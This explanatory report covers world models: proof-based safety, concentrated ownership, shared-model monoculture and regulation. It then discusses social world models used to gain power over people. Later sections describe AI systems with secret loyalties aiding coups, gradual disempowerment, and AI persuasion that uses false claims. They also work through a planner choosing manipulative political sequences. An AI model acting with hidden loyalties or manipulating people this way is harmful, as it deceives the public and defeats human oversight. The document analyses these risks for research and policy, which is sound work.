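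Under this scheme, people don't need to understand the AI that makes the plan, because the proof is about the plan. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For a reservoir, the world model could be the equations for inflow, release and overflow, and the specification could be "the level never exceeds 100". A powerful AI might search for the release schedule, while a small, well-tested program checks the proof that the schedule meets the specification.

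The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. By 2025 it was funding the mathematical tools and early work on applications.

A proof that a plan is safe covers only what the world model includes. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood, but there is a 2 percent chance that the model has left out something important, such as a blocked spillway. If the risk of a flood in that case is 5 percent, the overall risk is about 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the proven limit. Almost all of this risk comes from the possible gap in the model, so engineers would have to inspect the spillway to reduce it, because a better verifier wouldn't help.

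The specification can leave things out too, so a schedule that keeps the level below 100 might still flood a campsite downstream. Worden argues that a model meant to prevent harm has to predict people as well as physical events, because many harmful side effects of AI are social. He expects the social part to be much harder to build. A verifier could show that a release schedule keeps the water below the top of the dam, because the equations for a reservoir are well established, but no comparable equations exist for whether the campers will leave when told to.

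## Dependence on a few models and their owners

The owner of a world model decides whether outsiders may inspect it, when it changes and what it costs to use. If only a few companies own good models, their customers have little power to negotiate these terms. Customers who use the same model are also exposed to the same errors, and would be even if nobody owned it.

### What could concentrate ownership

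Training a large world model takes a lot of computing power, but developers can rent it. According to Zhang and colleagues, records that pair what a machine sensed with what it did are scarcer. Videos of traffic are plentiful, but they rarely show how far the driver turned the wheel. Developers mostly have to collect these paired records themselves by operating vehicles and robots.

Companies that already have many machines in use have an advantage because they collect more records. Suppose one company has 10,000 delivery robots that each work eight hours a day, and a newcomer has 20. The large company collects 80,000 hours of records a day and the newcomer collects 160. If the extra records make its robots better, the large company will sell more robots and collect even more records.

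This advantage matters more for some tasks than for others. V-JEPA 2-AC needed less than 62 hours of robot video to learn simple movements, so a newcomer doesn't need a fleet for that. Data on rare events is harder to collect. If a dangerous kind of skid happens once in 100,000 hours, the large company records between five and six a week, while the newcomer waits about 20 months for one on average.

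### A shuttle tested in its maker's simulator

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. The agency has to check how the shuttle handles dangerous situations that it can't stage often enough on real roads. The most useful simulator is often the manufacturer's own, because it contains confidential details of the shuttle's sensors, design and known faults. Without access to that simulator or an independently validated alternative, the agency depends on the manufacturer both to build the shuttle and to vouch for its safety.

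A manufacturer can give a misleading result without falsifying anything. Suppose the shuttle fails on 0.1 percent of trips in clear weather and 5 percent in snow. If 1 percent of the simulated trips take place in snow, the overall failure rate in the test is 0.15 percent. In a town where 20 percent of trips take place in snow, the rate would be 1.08 percent, about seven times as high. To calculate the town's rate, an agency needs separate results for snow and clear weather, not just the average.

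An agency can become more dependent on its supplier after the purchase. If changing suppliers would cost the agency $10 million in retraining and lost records, the current supplier can raise its price by almost that much before switching becomes worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues add that operators may gradually lose the ability to do the work without the system.

Countries can become dependent in the same way. A government with no domestic supplier may be unable to inspect, adapt or replace a foreign model that it uses for critical functions. Military allies who train in incompatible proprietary simulations may find it hard to operate together.

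### Who builds and funds world models

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues counted Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent among the leading large companies, and World Labs, AMI Labs and Odyssey among the startups. By November, the chipmaker AMD owned World Labs. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) gives the price as $8.2 billion and reports that Fei-Fei Li is now AMD's chief scientist. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) cites an estimate that the shares AMD issued were worth about $8 billion at closing. AMD expects the research to help it plan its chips and software, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*.

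Nvidia, AMD's main rival in AI chips, is involved at more stages than AMD, since it both sells the chips and develops the Cosmos models. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that Nvidia also invested in World Labs before the sale and agreed in September to pay $12.93 billion for the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nvidia also invested in AMI Labs' $1.03 billion funding round in March. According to Inc. Russia, its venture arm has invested in Reactor, a startup that runs world models for other companies. Companies in the field are therefore less independent of each other than their number suggests.

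Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns DeepMind and the robotaxi company Waymo. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* repeats a report that Waymo used DeepMind's Genie 3 to build a driving simulator. Alphabet thus has a general world model, a simulator based on it, and a fleet that can collect new data.

Other companies are combining too. The Indian Express reports that Amazon was in talks to buy the world-model company Decart, and that the carmaker Rivian had bought a simulation company, Third Dimension, to test self-driving software in-house. But new competitors also keep appearing. According to Infobae's *Exinvestigadores de Google DeepMind crean una startup* (2026), three former Genie researchers founded Emulate in August 2026, and a month later it was still negotiating to raise up to $700 million. Researchers who leave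 a large company keep their expertise but lose access to its fleet records.

### Open weights and separate industries

Open weights weaken an owner's control because customers can keep using a published version if the owner raises prices or goes bankrupt. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Cosmos models, and Inc. Russia reports that the video company Runway released its first open-weight world model in autumn 2026.

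Open language models have stayed fairly close to closed ones in capability. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind, and in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. A three-month lag matters little to an agency that takes two years to buy a shuttle. No one appears to have measured the lag for world models, and it could be longer because action records are scarce. An owner who publishes one version can still keep the next one closed.

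Tran, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, expects different companies to lead in generative, non-generative and industrial world models because each type needs different data. Industrial companies own the sensor records from jet engines and chemical plants, so a laboratory can have enormous computing power and still lack this data. China's factories also produce many such records, which US export controls on chips don't restrict.

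This is a good reason to doubt that one company will own every important world model, but it doesn't guarantee any particular customer a choice. Suppose five industries of equal size each have only one supplier. Each supplier then has a fifth of the total market, but no customer can choose between suppliers. An airline that wants a model of its engines may have to buy it from the engines' manufacturer.

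Access can spread further if models take little computing power to adapt. Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni (2026) trained a model, TerraNova, on 512 maps of the physical Earth, such as climate and vegetation, and 512 national statistics on subjects such as health and government. TerraNova isn't a world model in the sense used here, because it has no input for actions and they warn against using it to simulate policies. Training it took about 327 hours on one graphics processor. Adapting it to a new map from 300 measurements took 53 seconds on a laptop, or ten minutes without the laptop's graphics chip.

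Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni point out that this distributes the product but leaves the data, computing power and labour needed to produce it concentrated where they already were. For TerraNova, computing power for the final run is the smallest of these obstacles. The run took 327 hours, which cost about $1,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Collecting and aligning 1,024 datasets probably cost far more. Large video models need much more computing power, so this estimate doesn't apply to them.

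Users who adapt the model inherit its biases, but the developers' tests don't cover the new use. Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni warn that the model has learned least about the places where people are most likely to want its predictions, because those places have the fewest records. A thousand agencies could each have their own adapted version, but all the versions would share the same 366 million weights, with only about 416,000 additional numbers fitted to each agency's data.

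### When many institutions share a model's errors

*Monoculture* means that many decision-makers use the same model, or similar ones, so that their errors coincide. Suppose 100 flood agencies each have a 5 percent chance of missing a dangerous storm. On average, five miss each dangerous storm whether or not they share a model, but sharing one makes them more likely to miss the same storms.

| Arrangement | Average number of failures | Chance that at least one agency fails | Chance that all 100 fail |
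|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Five independent models, 20 agencies each | 5 | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 100 independent models | 5 | 99.4% | Practically zero |

Failing together is worse if the agencies depend on each other. Neighbouring towns can lend pumps and crews to five flooded towns, but not if all 100 have flooded. If the towns can't help each other and the damage adds up, the average loss is the same in every row.

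Sharing a model also has advantages. Engineers can correct a fault everywhere once one town has found it, and the model can learn from more storms. If these advantages reduced each agency's chance of failure to 3 percent, an average of three of the 100 agencies would fail, but in 3 percent of cases all 100 would still fail at once.

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each person it replaces. In an example with invented numbers, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm's manager ranks the good applicant first half the time, and prefers the good applicant to any given weak one 60 percent of the time. If both firms rely on their managers, one of them hires the good applicant in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent of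 cases.

An algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60 percent of the time and second 17 percent. If both firms use it, they hire its top two choices, which include the good applicant only 77 percent of the time. The algorithm is better than either firm's manager at picking one person, but the firm that picks second no longer has an independent opinion that could correct the first firm's mistake.

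Neither firm gains by returning to its manager while the other keeps the algorithm, because its chance of hiring the good applicant would fall from 38.5 to 37 percent. The problem disappears if the algorithm is good enough. For example, the firms do better by sharing it when it ranks the good applicant in its top two 90 percent of the time.

Buying models from different companies helps only if the models make different errors. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies.

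If two models fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a flood agency buys a second model to check the first, and each misses 5 percent of dangerous storms. If their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of dangerous storms are missed by both. That share rises to 2.6 percent, about ten times as high, if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

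The study by Kim and colleagues applies most directly to social world models built from language models. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison of physical world models, but models that learn from the same videos or start from the same Cosmos weights probably share some errors. Open weights can therefore make customers less dependent on an owner while increasing monoculture.

### A risk model shared across finance

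Aladdin is a platform from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Pension funds, insurers and rival asset managers use it to track their investments and estimate, for example, what they would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point. Aladdin shows that many institutions can come to use one system's predictions, although it relies heavily on conventional financial models and isn't a learned world model. In 2020 the *Financial Times* examined about a third of Aladdin's clients and found that they had $21.6 trillion on the platform.

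Suppose 50 funds rely on the same model, which understates the risk of a certain bond, so they all buy too much of it. When the funds learn of the error, they all sell. One sale lowers the price by only 0.2 percent, but 50 lower it by about 10 percent, which may force other investors to sell as well.

BlackRock usually replies that Aladdin's users choose their own assumptions and make their own investment decisions. This makes identical trades less likely, since a pension fund and an insurer have different aims. But both can underestimate the same risk if they get their estimate of it from the same source.

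Regulators have examined the general problem more than Aladdin itself. In December 2014 the US Financial Stability Oversight Council asked whether asset managers' reliance on outside providers for services such as risk management could threaten the financial system. The council has never designated BlackRock as systemically important. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, warned in 2024 about dependence on a few AI providers and about AI systems that lead traders to act alike. The Bank of England said in 2025 that a flaw in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk.

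The EU now supervises technology providers that it considers critical to finance. Its first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business but not BlackRock, which owns the investment platform Aladdin. Dependence on such systems is a plausible danger, but no regulator appears to have blamed Aladdin for a crisis.

### What current rules cover

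Tran finds only partial coverage in the United States. The generative AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers privacy, information security and suppliers, but was written mainly with language models in mind. The Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires tests against an adversary, but doesn't require testers to check whether the simulated world in which a system trained was accurate. Aviation, medical and nuclear regulators each cover the products in their own field.

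In a 2025 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to guard against depending on one AI supplier, for instance with contract terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere. The memorandum doesn't bind a city that buys a shuttle, and it exempts national security systems.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, two signs that a model is general-purpose are that its training used more than 10²³ operations and that it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A large video model such as Genie could meet both criteria. A joint-embedding model that produces only lists of numbers might not, even if a robot or a hospital relies on it. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and road vehicles mostly come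 under separate laws.

Of those laws, a 2022 EU regulation comes closest to solving the shuttle problem. A manufacturer that uses simulated tests to get a fully automated vehicle approved must show that the simulation is credible. The rule doesn't cover simulators used only for training, and the evidence goes to the approval authority, not to the city that buys the vehicle.

The EU's Data Act addresses the scarcity of records. Since September 2025, a factory that uses connected machines has been able to obtain the data they generate and pass it to another company. That company may not use the data to build a competing machine, and the right doesn't cover conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from the data. Outside finance, the AI Act comes closest to addressing monoculture. When the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, it can consider how many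 users the model has. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A model shared by 100 flood agencies would fall far short, even if every town in the region depended on it.

### What the proposals would achieve

Zhang and colleagues propose three remedies: shared infrastructure, safeguards that depend on how people use a model, and more public capacity to evaluate models. For the shared infrastructure, they want the US National AI Research Resource to fund public collections of robot records and public simulators. Suppose an established company has 1 million hours of records and a newcomer has 1,000. If both can also use a public collection of 100,000 hours, the company has about 11 times as many hours as the newcomer, instead of 1,000 times as many. The collection would help less with rare failures of a particular company's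 machines, and it would need updating as sensors change.

Public simulators would give agencies an alternative to the manufacturer's, but with a single official simulator, the same errors would affect every test. If it made wet leaves less slippery than they are, every shuttle could pass with the same fault. Two or three simulators from independent teams would cost more, but engineers could run real tests where the results disagreed.

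The Stanford institute that published these proposals has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Li was running World Labs when she co-wrote them. Large developers would benefit from public spending on data, so the institute and World Labs both have an interest in that recommendation. The arithmetic above still supports it, because newcomers would gain proportionally much more than large developers.

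Zhang and colleagues want safeguards to depend on how a model is used rather than on its technical category, because developers can outgrow or evade the thresholds for each category. This makes sense when one customer uses a model for games and another uses it to test vehicles. But reviewing each use separately can miss monoculture. A hundred agencies could each pass a review for a modest local use of the same model, while nobody considers what would happen if they all failed together. Regulators would also need to know which institutions use which model.

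Another proposal is to keep a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. The record would help investigators decide who was responsible for an accident, although they might not be able to interpret the inferred state of a joint-embedding model.

Zhang and colleagues want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. In the shuttle example, changing the share of snowy trips changed the result sevenfold. Even with access to the manufacturer's simulator, the agency would need some real trials to check its accuracy. If the simulator predicts failures on 5 percent of snowy trips, 200 real ones should produce about ten failures. If 25 fail, the agency has strong evidence that the simulator understates the danger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that methods for rigorous audits don't yet exist and that developers have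 most of the tools.

Governments can use contracts to get some of this access without a new law. An agency could require the right to examine the simulator, separate results for each kind of weather, notice before the model changes, and a copy of its records in a form another supplier can use. A town buying three shuttles is unlikely to get these terms, but fifty towns negotiating together might. They could agree on common terms and still buy from several manufacturers, to reduce the risk that one bad update stops service in all of them at once.

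## Using a model of society to gain power over it

The owner of a social world model can sell its predictions, or add a planner to search for the message, rule or sequence of moves that will make people react as the owner wants. In 1960 an American company tried something similar on voters.

### The People Machine

Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959, hoping computers could help the Democratic Party win elections. The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction* describes how its researchers fed 100,000 voter surveys into a program they called the People Machine. The researchers sorted voters into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", and issues into 52 clusters, according to an article by the historian Jill Lepore excerpted on the history site Bunk. They could then ask how each type would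 respond if John F. Kennedy took a particular position. Digital Trends' *The birth of big data* reports that an answer took about 40 minutes.

The People Machine predicted reactions to an action, as a social world model does. It had no planner, so people had to think of positions to test and compare the predictions themselves. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) opens by presenting it as a forerunner of language models that stand in for groups of voters.

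Simulmatics advised Kennedy to speak openly about his Catholicism and to take a strong position on civil rights. It predicted that attacks on his religion would win him support from people who worried about prejudice, including Jewish voters. Kennedy did both, won the Black and Jewish vote, and became president. The company claimed to have helped him win.

There is little evidence that Simulmatics' reports influenced Kennedy's campaign. Nobody can observe the same campaign without the reports, and Lepore found that many of the recommendations repeated what Kennedy's advisers already believed. Thomas Morgan, whose 1961 article in *Harper's* made the company famous, wrote that its influence on Kennedy's approach to religion was unknown. He thought that, at most, the simulation encouraged strategists who already agreed with it. Business Standard's *Before Google and Facebook* reports that Morgan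 had edited the company's reports and soon received a stake in it. His caution is more credible because he had a motive to exaggerate the company's influence.

Simulmatics's later work went badly. *The New York Times* cancelled a contract for the 1964 election after faulty trials. In Vietnam, the company's questionnaires made little sense in translation, and the Defense Department ended the project in 1967. That summer, the company predicted that violence would break out in Rochester, New York, at about 11 p.m. on Sunday 23 July. It is unclear whether a riot took place, but the company insisted that one had and that the police had defused it. Because the company could credit the police for a quiet night, its prediction was very hard to prove wrong. Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970.

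The New Republic is similarly unsure about Cambridge Analytica, which obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users to build targeted advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Both companies had a lot of data and well-known clients, but neither is evidence that they changed any votes.

### How a planner searches for a reaction

A planner scores each plan by the reactions that the model predicts and by how much the owner values them:

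score = Σ P(reaction | society, plan) × value of the reaction to the owner

Suppose a mayor wants the city council to abolish term limits. The mayor gives success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, so the score is the chance of success.

| Plan | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Propose the change openly | 30% |
| Combine it with a popular pension increase | 55% |
| Increase pensions, move the vote to the summer holidays, then propose the change | 70% |

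The planner recommends the third plan. The residents' interests count only if they affect the vote, because the mayor gave them no other value. With 20 possible moves at each of five steps, the planner could choose from 3.2 million sequences, and it would tend to pick one whose chance of success the model overestimates.

To use such a plan, the mayor needs accurate predictions of how these particular people will react to each move in it. The mayor also needs a way to act on people, such as control of the council's agenda or of a service that residents use every day. Finally, the mayor needs feedback on whether people reacted as predicted, in order to adjust the plan if they didn't.

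### Evidence on predicting reactions

Language models can often rank messages correctly in survey experiments, but they are much worse at predicting the size of an effect or what a particular person will do. The mayor's plan depends on a few councillors, so this weakness matters more for it than for a national advertising campaign.

Aaru's election simulator, Dynamo, creates its artificial voters from census data. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) notes that all earlier simulators of this kind were built for the United States, and it is an open question whether they work elsewhere. *ScioMind* (2026) simulates the 2024 US presidential election, but describes the result as an exploratory reconstruction of voters' reasoning, not a validated prediction.

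Parmar describes a scenario in which a marketing platform uses a social world model to predict how groups will respond to emotional messages. An attacker with ordinary access to the platform tests messages on the model until the attacker finds the ones that best exploit each group's weaknesses. Parmar's experiments didn't test this scenario. The scenario also covers only predicting reactions, so the attacker would still need a way to reach the groups.

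Parmar suggests protecting such a model from copying by limiting each user to fewer than 1,000 queries an hour. This limit would do little to stop an attacker from testing messages on the model, because trying 100 messages on 200 groups takes only 20,000 queries, which one user could make in less than a day.

### Evidence on persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

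| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

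The AI's main advantage was probably the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't prove that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

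In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

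The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention. Suppose an AI changes opinions by 10 points but reaches only 1 percent of voters, while an advertisement changes them by 0.2 points and reaches 80 percent. The AI moves the average voter by 0.1 points and the advertisement by 0.16. An owner with a large audience could therefore gain more from a mediocre persuader than a newcomer could from an excellent one.

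### Evidence on feedback

Large audiences also provide more feedback. Suppose changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a planner wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference between two messages. The planner would need about 6,300 conversations for each message. A service with a million suitable conversations a day could test more than 150 messages daily, while a local campaign with 5,000 conversations would have too few to compare two.

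The service also has to find out what people think afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the effect of each conversation because participants answered the same questions before and after it. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study, doesn't allow most of the transcripts to be published, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with results to train a persuasion model. Feedback doesn't guarantee improvement. The coached debaters could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion but improved by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

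### Whether simulating an audience helps

The researchers told the AIs in this study to persuade people by providing information. The AIs responded to what each person wrote and didn't simulate their audience beforehand. Their lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, so they didn't need a separate plan for each group.

Two earlier experiments come closer to testing whether predicting an audience's reactions helps. In 2023 Tappin and colleagues tested political advertisements on real people, then used machine learning to predict which one would work best on whom. In one of their two studies, this targeting outperformed the alternatives by an estimated 70 percent or more, but mainly on one of two issues. Using more than one fact about each person did not detectably improve the results. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to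 each reader. The messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than untailored ones.

None of these experiments shows that simulating an audience first makes persuasion more effective. Researchers could test this by having one AI try its arguments on simulated people before choosing among them, and another choose without that step. Both would use the same language model and write messages of the same length to randomly assigned participants.

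### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a protection against coups. To seize a country, a leader needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or warn others, but AI could do their work instead. The paper warns of AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

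Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. If AI replaces 80 of them, the chance rises to 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent.

Better prediction could have a similar effect. If a social world model helped the plotters choose 100 people who each had a 0.5 percent chance of exposing them, the plot would have a 61 percent chance of staying secret. But current models predict individuals poorly, and there are few past plotters to learn from. Replacing people looks like the greater danger because it doesn't require predicting what each person would do.

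The table applies the argument to a group that also has a social world model.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A few people control far more capable AI than anyone else | Partial. A few companies lead, but open language models have followed within about a year |
| The AI predicts how officers, officials and rivals will react, and finds a workable plan | Conjecture. In wargames, simulated leaders chose significantly different actions from human experts |
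| The AI wins over or misleads people who could stop the plan | Partial. AI can change strangers' opinions on policy, but a coup asks much more of people |
| AI systems replace people who might refuse | Conjecture for a whole army or government, though AI already does some of their tasks |
| The group predicts and prevents resistance for years | Partial. Governments have long used informers for this, but nobody knows how much a model would add |

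An elected leader could follow a slower version of this route without a coup. Like the mayor, the leader could look for a sequence of legal changes, each too small to provoke effective resistance. Governments have weakened courts and elections in this way without AI. A planner might make this easier, but that is conjecture, since it would have to predict reactions to several moves in a row.

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to prohibit AI from helping with coups, check AI systems for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several parties. The ban on helping with coups matters most if AI replaces soldiers and officials, because otherwise nothing would replace their ability to refuse to take part.

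### How institutions could hand over judgement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people for work, taxes, military service and attention. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less and people lose influence over them, though each change can look sensible to those who make it.

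Suppose a benefits office employs 20 people to review appeals, and each can handle 100 cases a year. A model then makes most decisions more accurately than the staff did, so over ten years the office cuts the team to two. The following year, a new kind of job becomes common, and the model wrongly refuses 3,000 people. The old team could have handled their appeals in a year and a half, but two reviewers would need 15 years. These people still have the right to appeal, but it is of little use to most of them because they would wait years for a decision.

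A social world model could make it harder for the public to correct officials' mistakes. Suppose a city replaces its public hearings with a simulation in which 70 percent of residents support a new road. If most real residents oppose the road, officials won't have a hearing where they could find out. They may also start to treat real objections as unusual because those objections conflict with the simulation.

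| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Institutions use AI because it improves average results | Good for many tasks |
| People lose the skill or confidence to overrule it | Mixed. Shown in some experiments, but studies of doctors disagree |
| Competition punishes institutions that keep people in charge | Plausible where AI is cheaper and results are easy to measure |
| Governments and companies that need people less also listen to them less | Partial. Some oil-rich governments that need few taxes are unresponsive, but researchers dispute the cause |
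| Changes in the economy, politics and culture reinforce each other until people can't reverse them | Conjecture |

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses equations to study how people and AI systems might develop together. In simulations, too little governance could allow one side to dominate or lead to arrangements that brought little benefit but were hard to leave. Too much governance could cause harm by suppressing development. These results follow from the assumed equations, so they show that such outcomes are consistent with one theory but don't show how likely they are in a real society.

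There is more evidence for the early steps of gradual disempowerment than for those of an AI-enabled coup, because institutions already rely on AI and researchers can observe the effects. The catastrophe itself is conjecture in both cases. Gradual disempowerment could make a coup easier, since a government that has replaced most of its staff with AI has fewer people who can refuse an order.

### Reasons to doubt these routes

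Society may be too unpredictable for long plans. If a model predicts each of five reactions correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sequence right only 33 percent of the time. Replanning helps, but some moves reveal the intention of the model's owner and can't be taken back. A mayor who tries to abolish the term limit and fails will face more suspicious councillors on the next attempt.

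A model's owners can also mislead themselves by trusting it too much. The New Republic cites a report that Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign manager trusted models that predicted victory in the Midwest, and that he dismissed the need for door-to-door canvassing in states such as Michigan. Clinton lost Michigan. These were ordinary campaign models, but a more detailed simulation could inspire the same confidence.

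This objection is weaker when the model's owner needs only a small advantage. Changing the votes of 1 percent of the electorate can decide a close election, and an owner with a large audience can correct poor predictions by trying many messages. The objection is stronger when the owner is planning a coup, because one general's unexpected refusal may be enough to stop it.

Rivals can use models of their own. If two parties have equally persuasive AIs and reach the same voters, much of their influence may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. But they point out that equal access for customers doesn't remove the supplier's power. A company that supplied both parties could decide which positions its model would argue for. Competition also offers little protection against gradual disempowerment,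 because it is one of the causes.

People may learn to resist this kind of influence. After the *Harper's* article, the People Machine "was greeted with near universal condemnation" (Spicer, *The People Machine*, 2020). The outcry didn't last, and within months Simulmatics had new corporate clients. So far, there is little evidence that people are harder to persuade when they know a message comes from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. However, people who learn that a campaign has tested its messages on simulated voters may behave differently from the simulated ones, which would make the model less accurate.

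A court can also block the mayor's plan, a messaging service can close fake accounts, and an army can disobey an illegal order. These institutional safeguards are the best reason to doubt that persuasive AI alone could give a small group control of a country. They work only while the institutions have people who understand what is happening and whose cooperation the group needs. Both routes would remove these conditions, gradually or suddenly.

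### Mediation and manipulation

A model of people can also help them reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select statements for the group. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

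The whole project included more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The Habermas Machine is technically much like the mayor's system. It contains a small social world model, which predicts reactions to each statement, and a planner, which uses those predictions to choose one.

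The mayor decides the outcome in advance and searches for a way to obtain it, while the mediator searches for a statement that the members would support. The members also know what the process is for and can read, criticise and reject the result. The mayor's plan would probably fail if residents understood why the vote was held during the summer holidays. A good test is therefore whether a method would still work if the people it affects knew how it worked and why its owner was using it.

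An AI with a worthy aim can still fail this test. The AI that raised money for Save the Children served a good cause, but donors who learned that it had used false claims would have reason to feel manipulated. An AI can persuade people without manipulating them if it gives accurate reasons and says whom it works for, because people are then free to check those reasons.

Mediation can become manipulation without any visible change. Suppose the model predicts that 80 percent of a group would accept one statement and 79 percent another, and the system's owner prefers the second for commercial reasons. The owner could adjust the planner to choose it, and the group would see only a reasonable statement that most members support. One such choice would make little difference, but if thousands of groups used the same mediator, the owner could move many decisions in the same direction, and no group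 could detect this from its own discussion. An auditor would need to see the rejected statements, their predicted support and the rule used to choose the final statement.
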